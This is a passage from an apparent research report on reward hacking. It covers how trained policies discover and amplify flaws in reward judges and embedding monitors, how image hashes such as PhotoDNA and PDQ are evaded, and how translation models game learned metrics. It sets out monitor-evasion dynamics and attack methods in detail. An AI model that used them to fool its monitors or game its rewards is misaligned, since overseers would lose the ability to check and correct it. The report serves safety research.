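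These figures are minimums, and a large KL divergence does not prove exploitation, since a policy can move many nats by changing its formatting. The minimum does show how large the KL penalty β in the training objective has to be. If unflagged bad outputs earn Δ more reward than all other outputs, the policy that maximizes the objective multiplies their odds by e^(Δ/β). They make up half of all outputs when Δ/β is about 7.6. With Δ = 1, they make up about 7% of outputs at β = 0.2 and 92% at β = 0.1. These percentages assume that training reaches the optimum, which a short run may never do.

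### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to apply optimization pressure involves no training. One draws n outputs from the policy, scores them all and keeps the best. Researchers commonly give the KL divergence of this procedure as

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 3.6 nats for n = 100 and 6.6 for n = 2,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound, not an equality. If no two outputs have the same score and no output has a probability above δ, the true value is at most 2n(n − 1)δ lower. The formula is therefore nearly exact for long texts with a numerical score, since any particular long text is extremely improbable.

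The formula for best-of-n distance can be far off when there are only a few outcomes. In Beirami and colleagues' example, a policy has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n is, selection moves the policy by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The same arithmetic applies to a yes-or-no score, with ties broken at random. Suppose the unflagged bad outputs in the earlier example score 1 and everything else scores 0. Best-of-2,000 then returns one of them 63% of the time, at a true distance of 4.1 nats, whereas the formula gives 6.6.

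The size of the divergence also depends on its direction. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − ln n for the divergence from the reference policy to the selected one. For n = 100, this bound is about 94 nats, compared with 3.6 nats in the usual direction.

### Discovery

A reward can only change the frequency of outputs that the policy samples, so it helps to separate discovery, when the policy first samples a flaw, from amplification, when reward makes the flaw more common. The 1/(qm) formula covers only discovery.

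*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) measured how far apart the two can be. The study trained a small language model on mathematics problems with an LLM judge as its only reward. Such judges sometimes accept an empty answer, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". (This report calls accepting a wrong answer a miss, while Lyu and colleagues call it a false positive.) For each of 14 such patterns, they measured how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. Each pattern's "exposure" is the product of these two rates and the 256 outputs in a step, or 256 · qm. This is the expected number of rewarded copies per step.

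The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Ranking patterns by the judge's error rate alone would have identified that pattern in only 6 of the 12. Each exploited pattern had received between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began, and the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92 within the 300 steps of a main run.

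In the worked example, the exposure is 256 × 0.0005 = 0.128 per step. The first reward arrives after about 8 steps, but collecting 234 rewards at a constant rate would take 1,800. Reinforcement would shorten this, since the winning patterns in the main runs collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial rate. But the 0.0005 may be spread over several unrelated flaws, which the policy would have to learn separately. The count of a few hundred rewards comes from one small model and may not hold for other models or for embedding monitors, but the product of the two rates applies to any monitor.

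Some flaws are too rare to matter in a run of this length. Only 19 of 174,760 outputs from Lyu and colleagues' original policy fell into any of the 14 patterns, and no run showed exploitation unless they first planted the patterns through fine-tuning.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead planted the flaw in the judge, which gave a bonus for a feature such as certain words or self-praise. The policy never exploited the bonus in two of eight settings. In the other six, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It began at steps 460 and 478 for the two features that were most clearly rarer in good answers than in poor ones, and between steps 68 and 116 for three that were about equally common in both. The task reward probably suppressed the two rarer features before the policy had sampled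 them often enough to learn the bonus.

### Amplification

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for what happens next. Let x be the share of outputs that exploit a flaw. In the simplest case, where a single parameter of the policy controls x, it grows at the rate

dx/dt = η · [x(1 − x)]² · g

where η is the learning rate and g is the gap between the average advantage of exploiting outputs and that of all others. (The advantage is the number by which the update multiplies an output's gradient.) An x of zero stays at zero. When x is small, growth is very slow, because the policy seldom samples the flaw and each update then changes its probability only slightly.

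The gap depends on the update rule as well as the reward. If the rule uses raw rewards, g is the difference in reward. Most experiments described here use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several outputs for each prompt, then subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get each output's advantage. If one output in a group of eight gets a reward and the others get nothing, its advantage is about 2.5, whether the reward was large or small.

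The table shows how long x takes to reach 50%, in units of 1/η, if exploiting outputs earn 1 and all others earn 0. The last row is for an idealized rule that multiplies the odds of exploitation by a fixed factor in each unit of time.

| Update rule | Starting from x = 0.05% | Starting from x = 0.0005% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 2,014 | about 200,000 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | about 820 | about 81,000 |
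| GRPO, very large groups | 89 | 894 |
| Fixed multiplication of the odds | 7.6 | 12.2 |

Learning rates are not comparable between rules, so the times are best compared within each row. Making the flaw a hundred times rarer makes amplification take a hundred times as long in the first two rows, but only 1.6 times as long in the last, where the time is approximately the KL distance ln(1/x). KL divergence therefore makes rare flaws look much easier to reach than they are in ordinary training with small groups. Lyu and colleagues' results fit the slower rules, because the time to exploitation was nearly inversely proportional to exposure.

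The rate of honest success also affects the gap. In the same experiments, the vulnerable judges at first accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and it never exploited the judge only on the easy ones.

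Wang and colleagues found that varying the judge's bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed how fast exploitation spread once it had begun. Group normalization is a likely reason. Once the bonus causes most of the differences in reward within a group, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out its size. The difficulty of producing the rewarded feature mattered more than the size of the bonus. A required format that the model could follow only 66% of the time, even when told to, took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of high-scoring outputs.

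Mroueh (2025) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that GRPO with yes-or-no rewards and a KL penalty converges to a higher probability of success than the reference policy had. "Success" here means only that the output earned the reward, so the proof also covers wrongly accepted outputs, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*.

### Random and systematic errors

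Two monitors with the same miss rate can fail in different ways. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is truly good or bad, and systematic if its probability depends on some other property of the prompt or output.

Take a monitor with random errors that misses a fraction m of bad outputs and flags a fraction f of good ones, with a penalty of λ for each flag. A bad output pays an average penalty of λ(1 − m) and a good one pays λf. Bad behaviour is therefore worthwhile only if its task reward is higher by more than

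λ(1 − m − f)

With both error rates at 5%, the monitor keeps 90% of its deterrent effect, and the policy cannot reduce this by changing how its bad outputs look. In an example from Wong and colleagues' coding environment, a simulated monitor makes random errors and is 90% accurate. Hacking would then earn an average reward of 0.8, and an honest attempt about 1.25. In practice, such monitors restrained hacking at least as well as real ones of similar or higher accuracy.

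If the errors are systematic, the same 5% miss rate may come from one recognizable kind of bad output that always passes. A policy that switches to this kind is never penalized, and the miss rate rises from 5% to 100% although the monitor has not changed.

Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on arithmetic problems. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly slowed training. By contrast, when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model mostly kept its correct reasoning, added the word, and stopped improving at a mediocre level. The outcome depended largely on how common the triggering behaviour was at the start and whether it went along with correct answers. Rare triggers that went along with wrong answers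 became rarer.

A policy cannot learn to cause random errors, but these errors can still lower its final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies, found that this can happen when the training budget is fixed or there is a KL penalty. They also found that one model collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped.

An embedding monitor with a fixed encoder and threshold gives the same output the same verdict every time, so its errors are not random in this sense. At least some of them probably follow a pattern that a policy could learn, because encoders place similar texts close together, and the neighbours of a missed output will often be missed too. Errors also cluster in simpler checkers. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, scored 24,998 groups of eight answers with rule-based checkers and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same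 group. Some of this correlation may arise only because all eight answers are to the same problem.

However, systematic errors do not always grow during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training with software tests that accept some wrong programs. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not rise in any of its three sets of runs, and it fell in one. The tests still distinguished correct programs from wrong ones on average, and the policies evidently did not learn to exploit the exceptions.

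### Comparing a policy with a human attacker

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that most plans for aligning a main AI system rely on helper systems, and that many of these plans will fail if the helpers are exploitable. On this view, the main system is an attacker on its own monitor. Most research on attacks is about human attackers, and the differences between a human attacker and an AI system affect how far its results apply here.

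Someone trying to get a banned picture past a hash must keep it recognizable, so studies of such attacks usually limit how much the picture can change. A policy has no original to preserve, so it can replace its entire output with anything else that earns the reward.

A person attacking the monitor may have its weights, whereas a policy trained against it usually gets one number per output. The policy received 76,800 of these numbers in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs and 128,000 in one of Egashira and colleagues'. A person may be satisfied with a single success, but reward will make a pattern common in a policy's outputs only if the pattern works across many prompts.

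The policy must still earn its task reward, which rules out many outputs that would satisfy the monitor. But this requirement also helps the policy discover flaws in the monitor that happen to accompany good work, as the experiments with planted triggers and bonuses showed.

The formulas above contain only frequencies and rewards, so they apply whether or not the policy intends to deceive its monitor. A policy that did try to deceive it might sample unflagged bad outputs more often from the start, which would raise qm and make both discovery and amplification happen earlier.

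Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that, for rare flaws, a policy is a weaker attacker than a person, since it learns less from each query and has to find a flaw by chance before it can use it. One of their judges accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems. A person who knew the trick could have used it at once, but the unplanted policy almost never tried it. White-box attackers can also exploit flaws using text that no one would write by chance. When Tiwari and colleagues optimized 100 added tokens against a small reward model for mathematical reasoning, its average score for flawed solutions rose from 0.24 to 0.95.

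But a policy's freedom to rewrite its solution can outweigh these handicaps. The same gradient attack failed on another reward model, whose score for flawed solutions fell from 0.66 to 0.44. That model scores a solution by its worst step, so adding text helps only if it makes the flawed step itself look better. A policy can instead leave the flawed step out. Policies trained against such reward models reached scores above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. The model that had resisted the gradient attack rewarded minimal text with too little substance to contain a mistake. One failed search does not prove that no harmful token sequence exists, but the attack covered only a small part of the space that the policy could explore.

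## Deliberate attacks on perceptual hashes and learned metrics

A hash that rarely makes mistakes by chance may still be easy to fool on purpose. Security researchers have tested this mostly on image hashes. They alter a harmless picture until it collides with a stored one, or alter a copy of a stored picture until it no longer matches.

An attack only counts if the altered picture still looks like the original, so every study needs a measure of change. The usual one is the L2 distance, which treats each picture as a list of pixel values and takes the straight-line distance between the two lists. Dividing this distance by the square root of the number of values gives the change per pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 per pixel means pixels have typically become lighter or darker by a tenth of the full range. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2022), in *Adversarial Detection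 Avoidance Attacks*, regard a change of this size as very small.

### Attacks with full access

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2021), in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, attacked nine hashes with white-box access. Three computed patterns of brightness by fixed rules, and six used neural networks trained to classify photographs. An attack succeeded only if the altered picture got the same 256-bit hash as one particular other photograph. This happened for 94% to 100% of pairs, depending on the hash. The same hashes collided by chance at most 0.2% of the time, so a low rate of accidental collisions did not indicate resistance to attack.

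Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer also point out that a collision at any intermediate step of the computation carries through to every later step. Likewise, if a monitor applies a probe to an embedding, it can't distinguish two outputs with the same embedding, and retraining the probe without changing the encoder doesn't remove the collision. In Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer's tests, collisions transferred well between hashes built on the same kind of network, but much less well between simple and learned hashes. They therefore suggest using a simple hash and a learned hash together.

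Anonymous researchers produced collisions for Apple's NeuralHash soon after its release, according to *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023). This did not surprise Prokos and colleagues, because NeuralHash is a standard convolutional network, so an attacker can compute its gradients directly.

PhotoDNA took longer to break, partly because Microsoft kept its design secret and made companies sign confidentiality agreements to use it. That protection ended in March 2026, when Deryck and colleagues published a mathematical description of a function whose outputs matched PhotoDNA's exactly on a large set of test images. They used it to produce exact collisions and evasions in seconds or minutes on a laptop, with success rates at or near 100%. Earlier attacks had needed hours on parallel machines and achieved only near-collisions. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed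 that at least some of the new attacks work on the version now in use.

Replacing a compromised hash function is a lot of work because the operator has to recompute the hash of every stored picture. A developer who relies on keeping a monitor's weights secret runs a similar risk, since a single leak can end protection that may have lasted for years.

### Why gradients and near-linearity help the attacker

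Computing a gradient takes about as much computation as running the function a few times. An attacker who can't compute gradients has to estimate them by trying changes and observing the results. Jain and colleagues note that the number of trials needed for a good estimate grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Differentiability can therefore save an attacker thousands of queries per step.

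A gradient describes the function only near the current picture. If the function curves sharply, the gradient soon becomes inaccurate, and the attacker must recompute it after each small step. Deryck and colleagues found that PhotoDNA is piecewise linear, which means that the space of pictures divides into regions and the function is exactly linear within each one, so the gradient is constant there.

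Linearity also lets many tiny changes add up. Suppose one component of a hash is w·x, where x contains 10,000 pixel values and each weight in w is either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising or lowering each pixel value by 0.01 at random typically moves the component by about 0.01. Raising the values with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, again by 0.01 each, moves it by 1, which is a hundred times as far. In general, this ratio is the square root of the number of pixel values, so it grows with the size of the picture.

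For one hash, Jain and colleagues worked out exactly how small a successful change can be. The hash is a version of pHash, a common simple hash, without the final step that turns its numbers into bits. It reduces a picture to 32 by 32 pixels and then computes 64 numbers, h(x) = Ax, where the 64 rows of the matrix A have length one and are at right angles to each other. A change δ to the small picture therefore moves the hash by

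‖Aδ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

with equality when δ is a combination of the rows of A. To move the hash by T, the attacker needs a change of size at least T, and a change of exactly size T is enough if it keeps every pixel within the valid range. The largest threshold that Jain and colleagues tested was 1.6. Spread over 1,024 pixels, this is 1.6/32 = 0.05 per pixel. When they attacked the same hash without using any of this theory, they needed between 0.050 and 0.077 per pixel, so the search had come close to the best possible result.

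The same matrix shows that a picture of 1,024 pixels can change in 960 independent directions without affecting the 64 numbers. Any two pictures that differ only in those directions collide exactly.

NeuralHash is a deep network, but Bhatia and Meng (2022) found that it too is approximately linear, and used this to attack it. Near-linearity would also help a policy that receives only scores, because small changes that each improve the score a little would tend to improve it further when combined.

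### Attacks without inside knowledge

In most black-box studies of hashes, the attacker can hash any picture and see the full output, which is more information than a policy usually gets.

Jain and colleagues attacked five simple hashes in this way, including pHash and Facebook's 256-bit PDQ. They ran 10,000 evasion attacks on each hash at each of four thresholds, letting the change to the image grow until the attack succeeded. Every attack worked except on one image with one hash. Even at the loosest thresholds, a change of at most 0.1 per pixel was enough to evade PDQ for 73% of images and the other hashes for 84% to 100%. They allowed up to 8 million queries per image, but most images needed a few hundred rounds of 800 queries.

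An operator could respond by loosening the threshold, so that an altered picture has to move farther to escape. In the linear case, doubling the threshold only doubles the change the attacker needs. False positives can rise much faster. Jain and colleagues compared 500,000 unrelated photographs with a list of 100,000 references to estimate how many of the 4.5 billion images sent daily on WhatsApp a scanner would wrongly flag. The table gives their estimates for PDQ.

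| Bits that may differ, out of 256 | Images wrongly flagged per day | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 million | 0.1% |
| 70 | 7 million | 0.2% |
| 85 | 135 million | 3% |
| 90 | 1.6 billion | 36% |

The figure in the first row is probably too high. Four of the five hashes gave about 5 million false flags at their tightest threshold, which suggests that most of these matches were real duplicates in the test photographs. Jain and colleagues assumed there were none. But duplicates cannot explain the steep rise in the last two rows. Loosening the threshold from 30 to 90 multiplied the false flags by about 320, and the attacks on PDQ still succeeded every time.

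The operator would catch few new alterations by also adding known altered pictures to the list of references, because Jain and colleagues could make their attack produce a different hash each time it ran on the same picture.

Prokos and colleagues tested collision attacks on 30 pairs of photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the altered picture came closer to its target than any two different pictures in a set of 157 were to each other. Their best version succeeded for 90% of pairs with PhotoDNA and all pairs with PDQ. An attack on PhotoDNA took about four hours. With PDQ, further optimization could produce an exact match, but only by adding a lot of visible noise.

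The result depended heavily on the search method. On the same 30 pairs, one standard method reached 63% with PhotoDNA and another only 3%. A third method attacked a neural network trained to imitate each hash, but none of the resulting collisions worked on the real hash. Someone who tried only that method might have concluded that both hashes were secure.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) developed a faster search in *Atkscopes*. They evaded pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash on all 50 test images, averaging between 19 and 138 rounds. Collisions with PDQ took them 65 rounds, compared with 600 to 6,000 in the earlier attack. At the earlier study's threshold for PhotoDNA, they succeeded every time and needed half an hour on an ordinary processor instead of four hours on a graphics card. Part of the PhotoDNA gain came from changing the images more, as the average L2 distance rose from 43 to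 96. For PDQ the distance stayed about the same, so the improvement came from the search itself.

### A dispute about budgets

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, argue that these studies make hashes look weaker than they are, because almost any black-box attack will eventually succeed if the attacker can change the picture freely and make millions of queries. They therefore attacked PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash with 100 photographs, limiting the attacker to about 5,000 queries per image and a change of less than 0.1 per pixel.

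They also set strict criteria for success, based on the share of bits that differ between two hashes. The hashes of most pairs of different pictures differ in more than 30% of their bits, while many ordinary edits change fewer than 10%. An evasion therefore had to change at least 30% of the bits, and a collision had to come within 10% of the target hash. Every collision attack failed by these criteria. Evasion succeeded for at most 1% of images with PDQ and 28% with NeuralHash.

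Their general conclusion omits an exception, PhotoDNA, which their best attack evaded for 92% of images within the same limits. The table shows their results alongside the earlier ones, using their conversions to a common scale. It gives their collision results at a looser standard of 30%, which is closer to the one Prokos and colleagues used.

| Attack | Study | Queries per image | Change per pixel | Success |
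|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA evasion | Madden and colleagues | 5,000 | under 0.1 | 92% |
| PhotoDNA evasion | Prokos and colleagues | 30,000 | 0.2 | 90% |
| PDQ evasion | Madden and colleagues | 5,000 | under 0.1 | 1% |
| PDQ evasion | Jain and colleagues | up to 8 million | 0.1 | 73% |
| PhotoDNA collision | Madden and colleagues | 5,000 | under 0.1 | 0% |
| PhotoDNA collision | Prokos and colleagues | 2 million | 0.19 | 83% |
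| PDQ collision | Madden and colleagues | 5,000 | under 0.1 | 0% |
| PDQ collision | Prokos and colleagues | 600,000 | 0.42 | 100% |

The studies disagree on few facts. Both found PhotoDNA easy to evade, and Madden and colleagues did it with a sixth as many queries as the other study. For PDQ evasion, both studies permitted about the same amount of change, but one allowed up to 1,600 times as many queries. The collision studies differ in both the number of queries and the amount of distortion, so it is harder to tell which mattered more.

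The distortion figures are also uncertain. The figure of 0.19 for PhotoDNA collisions seems to be based on images of 256 by 256 pixels. Prokos and colleagues mention images of 400 by 400, for which the same L2 distance would be 0.07 or 0.12 per pixel, depending on whether the three colour channels are counted separately. Some of their collisions may therefore have met the limit of 0.1.

Whether 5,000 queries is a realistic limit depends on where the hash runs. A platform that hashes pictures on its own servers can notice someone uploading thousands of variants. If the hash runs on the user's phone, as Apple proposed, the platform cannot count the queries. Madden and colleagues also set the limit because their copies of the hashes ran slowly and could not process images in parallel.

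The strict standard for evasion also favours the hashes, because in practice an altered picture's hash only has to differ from the original's by more than the operator's threshold. Jain and colleagues regard thresholds of 30 and 70 bits as typical for PDQ, or 12% and 27% of the hash's length. When Madden and colleagues required only 10% of the bits to change, their attacks evaded PDQ for 64% of images, NeuralHash for 99% and PhotoDNA for 100%.

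Limits on pixel change exclude some easy evasions. Madden and colleagues also tried four ordinary edits available in any photo program, without optimizing them or limiting the pixel change. One of these edits changed at least 30% of the hash bits for 96% to 100% of images with all three hashes. Such an edit changes many pixel values but leaves the subject of the picture clear.

Madden and colleagues attribute the failed attacks to random variation in the hashes. An attacker without gradients estimates them by making a small change to the picture, measuring how far the hash moves, and dividing that distance by the size of the change. But when a picture changes slightly, some bits of its hash flip more or less at random. If this noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the change has a size of 0.001, the division turns the noise into an error of 100. They estimate that the signal can then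 have less than a ten-thousandth of the noise's power.

Averaging reduces such noise only slowly. The attacker would have to average about 10,000 estimates to make the signal as strong as the noise, which is twice the budget of 5,000 queries. This calculation fits the failures against PDQ and the successes of attackers with hundreds of thousands of queries. It doesn't fit the results for PhotoDNA, which Madden and colleagues evaded easily, so for PhotoDNA it must overstate the noise or understate the attacker's options.

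They also tested added noise as a defence. Randomly flipping 10% of the hash bits lowered the evasion success rate from 92% to 27% for PhotoDNA and from 28% to 2% for NeuralHash. But the attacks on PhotoDNA still succeeded every time when an evasion had to change only 10% of the bits. The noise also makes an unaltered copy differ from its reference in about a tenth of its bits, so the operator has to use a looser threshold.

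Two results from 2026 weaken the case for relying on a query limit. First, white-box attacks on PhotoDNA now need no queries to the operator's system, because anyone with Deryck and colleagues' description can compute the hash and its gradients. Second, Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues (2026) used language models to write and improve programs that search for collisions (*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms*). They scored each program on its success rate, number of queries and distortion, where lower is better. The search reduced the best starting score by 41% for NeuralHash, 38% for PDQ, 34% for pHash and 8% for PhotoDNA. The programs matched or exceeded the success rates of existing black-box attacks with substantially fewer queries and less distortion.

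The number of queries a hash can withstand therefore falls whenever someone finds a better search method, and AI systems can now help find one. Madden and colleagues' results are good evidence about a limited attacker using 2024 methods, but they do not establish a query budget that will remain safe.

The training runs described earlier gave a policy between 76,800 and 128,000 scores, which is more than Madden and colleagues allowed for one image. But a policy's queries are spread over many prompts, and each returns a single number. Of these attacks, Prokos and colleagues' evasion of PhotoDNA is the closest to this situation, because it used only the answers "match" and "no match". By Madden and colleagues' count, it took about 30,000 of these answers to evade the hash with one picture.

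### Learned hashes and simple ones

Learned hashes are used mainly because they recognize copies with ordinary distortions better than simple hashes do. However, they appear to be more vulnerable to an attacker who knows their weights. In Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer's experiments, the learned hashes were more accurate, but smaller changes to the picture were enough to force a collision.

| 256-bit hashes | Distorted copies matched to the right picture | Success of collision attacks | Average change, as an L2 loss |
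|---|---|---|---|
| Three simple hashes | 61% to 62% | 97% to 100% | 0.022 to 0.032 |
| Six learned hashes | 77% to 88% | 94% to 100% | 0.001 to 0.004 |

A successful attack on even the most resistant learned hash took less than a fifth of the change needed for the least resistant simple hash. The comparison covers only networks trained to classify images, without any training against attacks.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference between NeuralHash, which is learned, and pHash. This comparison is fairer than most because the two hashes' thresholds allow almost the same share of bits to differ, 18% and 19%. Evading NeuralHash took an average of 19 rounds and an L2 distance of 31, compared with 122 rounds and a distance of 66 for pHash. Collisions with NeuralHash also needed a smaller distance, 49 compared with 79. But they were harder to find, taking 762 rounds instead of 239,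 and one of the 50 attempts failed.

Learned hashes vary widely in how well they resist attackers who have no access to gradients. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to evade eight of these hashes with the total L2 distance limited to 40, 90 and 180. The figures below are averages over the three limits. At the limit of 180, the pictures were considerably damaged.

| Hash | White-box evasion | Black-box evasion | Collisions between unrelated images |
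|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 100% | 73.1% | 0% |
| NeuralHash | 100% | 35.2% | 0% |
| HybridHash | 100% | 22.0% | 0.1% |
| SimDINO | 100% | 16.6% | 0% |
| DINOHash | 100% | 15.6% | 0% |
| ViT2Hash | 100% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| C-PDNA | 94.2% | 0% | 5.9% |
| C-PDQ | 94.7% | 0% | 100% |

White-box attacks succeeded almost every time against all eight, so white-box tests hardly distinguish between them. Black-box success rates ranged from 0% to 73%. These rates are more useful to a developer who expects a policy to have access only to scores, but they depend on the attack Sun and colleagues chose, and a better search could raise them.

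SSCD, the hash most vulnerable to black-box attack, is a learned descriptor for detecting copied images. Its output is a vector of real numbers, much like the embeddings in a similarity monitor, which may be part of why it is vulnerable. Every small change to the image moves the score a little, whereas a bit in a binary hash changes only when the image crosses some boundary, so many small changes give the attacker no feedback. However, SimDINO also uses features from a pretrained network and was much harder to evade, so the form of the output cannot be the whole explanation.

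Researchers also use learned metrics to judge whether an altered picture still looks like the original. The best known is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares two pictures by the activity they cause in the middle layers of an image classifier. Zhang and colleagues ran each of their attacks twice, once keeping the L2 distance small and once keeping the LPIPS distance small. Across eight comparisons, covering evasion and collision for four hashes, optimizing for LPIPS gave a lower LPIPS distance in five but a higher L2 distance in all eight.

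This could mean that the attack found changes that LPIPS underrates, or that LPIPS correctly allowed larger changes that people would hardly notice. Zhang and colleagues did not ask people to rate the pictures, so their results cannot show which explanation is right. The same uncertainty arises whenever a developer rewards a policy for closeness in a learned space.

### Training a hash against attacks

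The usual way to make a neural network more robust is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks on the network during training and teach it to resist them. In *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training to fine-tune DINOHash, a hash built on the features of a large pretrained image model, for 20,000 steps on AI-generated pictures. In their tests, attacks almost always succeeded against the older systems, while DINOHash resisted them much better.

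They also found that deep hashes are generally more robust than image classifiers, and that longer hashes are harder to attack. This may be because an attacker can fool a classifier by raising one class score above the others, but has to flip many bits to move a hash past its threshold. If so, a monitor that measures distance to references may be harder to fool than one that applies a single linear probe to the same embedding.

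Later tests were less favourable to DINOHash. Sun and colleagues evaded it every time with white-box access, as the table shows. Their changes were probably larger than those used in its training, and adversarial training usually gives little protection against changes larger than those it covers. With black-box access they evaded it 15.6% of the time, less than half the rate for NeuralHash. But SimDINO did almost as well, at 16.6%, so DINOHash's advantage over NeuralHash may come largely from better features rather than adversarial training.

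Adversarial training can also make a hash useless by causing it to match everything, so a low evasion rate means little without the false-positive rate. One version of Singhi and colleagues' training led the network to give every picture the same hash, which nobody can evade. C-PDNA and C-PDQ, at the bottom of the table, were trained for provable robustness. No black-box attack succeeded against either, but C-PDQ also matched every pair of unrelated pictures at the threshold Sun and colleagues used.

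Sun and colleagues propose a two-part defence that leaves the hash unchanged. The matcher adds random noise to both pictures many times and takes the majority verdict, a method called randomized smoothing. The owner of a picture also alters it slightly before publishing it, so that later copies are easier to recognize. The table shows how much each part contributed, averaged over the eight hashes.

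| Defence | White-box evasion | Black-box evasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Smoothing only | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Smoothing and altered references | 11.8% | 1.3% |

Most of the protection against black-box attacks came from altering the picture before publication, so that the attacker has to start from the altered version. A developer monitoring a policy cannot do this, because the policy writes its own outputs. Only smoothing would carry over to this setting, and it reduced black-box evasion by less than three percentage points. The full defence also made some hashes worse at recognizing ordinary edits. The share of edited copies that SSCD missed, for example, rose from 0.5% to 23.6%.

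### What changes with text

An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but has to replace a token with a different one. A gradient with respect to a token's vector gives only a rough guide to the effect of a replacement, because the new token's vector may be far from the old one. The attacker therefore has to test candidates. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of 200 tokens has about 10 million versions that differ in one token, and about 50 trillion that differ in two. An attacker could test all the single replacements with a lot of computation, but not all the pairs.

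Gradients are still useful for choosing which replacements to test. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) used them to write passages that language models rated as similar to unrelated texts. Inserting such a passage into an irrelevant document could move the document from rank 1,000 in search results to the top three. The researchers could also make the passages natural enough to pass a filter that rejects improbable text.

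Text also lacks a good equivalent of the limit on pixel change. A small enough change to a picture almost never alters what it shows, so researchers can assume the true label stays the same. In a text, changing one word can reverse the meaning, so a limit of a few word changes allows some edits that alter the meaning and excludes most faithful paraphrases.

For a policy, the probability of a text matters more than the number of words that change. Suppose an attacker uses gradients to find a 100-token string that fools a monitor, and the policy's starting distribution gives each token a probability of one in a million in context. To produce this string every time, the policy would have to move 100 · ln(1,000,000), or about 1,380 nats, from that distribution. It would almost certainly never sample the string in training, and so never be rewarded for it.

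Rewording is much easier to reach, and a neutral technical style was enough to get some hacks past Belenky and colleagues' probe. If a policy writes in such a style 1% of the time, always using it requires a move of only 4.6 nats. At the initial 1% rate, a training step with 256 outputs would already contain two or three examples.

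## What happens when a policy is trained against a monitor

Few researchers have trained a policy directly against an embedding monitor. The closest experiments come from machine translation, where a learned metric scores a translation by its similarity to a human reference and training uses the score as a reward. The policy is then rewarded for collisions, which here are bad translations that the metric rates as close to the reference.

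### Translation systems and learned similarity metrics

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared six metrics as rewards. BLEU counts the word sequences a translation shares with the reference, and BERTScore matches the embeddings of their tokens. BARTScore uses the probability a language model assigns to a text. BLEURT, COMET and UniTE are neural networks trained to predict human ratings.

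The researchers first trained small translation models on human translations between English and German, Chinese or Finnish, in both directions. They then fine-tuned each model on one metric at a time and used the other metrics as checks. For each source sentence x, the model proposed 12 translations ŷ, and training minimized the expected loss

Σ P(ŷ | x) · Δ(ŷ, y)

where Δ(ŷ, y) is low when the metric rates ŷ as close to the reference y. This method needs only the metric's scores, not its gradients. Counting two versions of UniTE, there were 42 combinations of metric and language direction.

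In 34 of the 42 runs, BLEU fell by at most 39%, and usually by much less. In the other eight it fell by more than half, mostly to near zero. The reward was BARTScore in five of those eight runs and BLEURT in the other three. The table shows some examples, with each change measured at the step where the reward peaked.

| Reward and direction | Change in the reward | Change in BLEU | Step of the peak |
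|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT, English to German | +15.0% | −100% | 5,750 |
| BLEURT, English to Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | 3,500 |
| BLEURT, English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | 1,400 |
| BLEURT, German to English | +0.4% | −1.3% | 100 |
| BARTScore, German to English | +39.0% | −99.7% | 1,900 |
| COMET, English to German | +13.4% | −14.8% | 550 |
| BERTScore, English to German | +0.7% | +0.7% | 100 |

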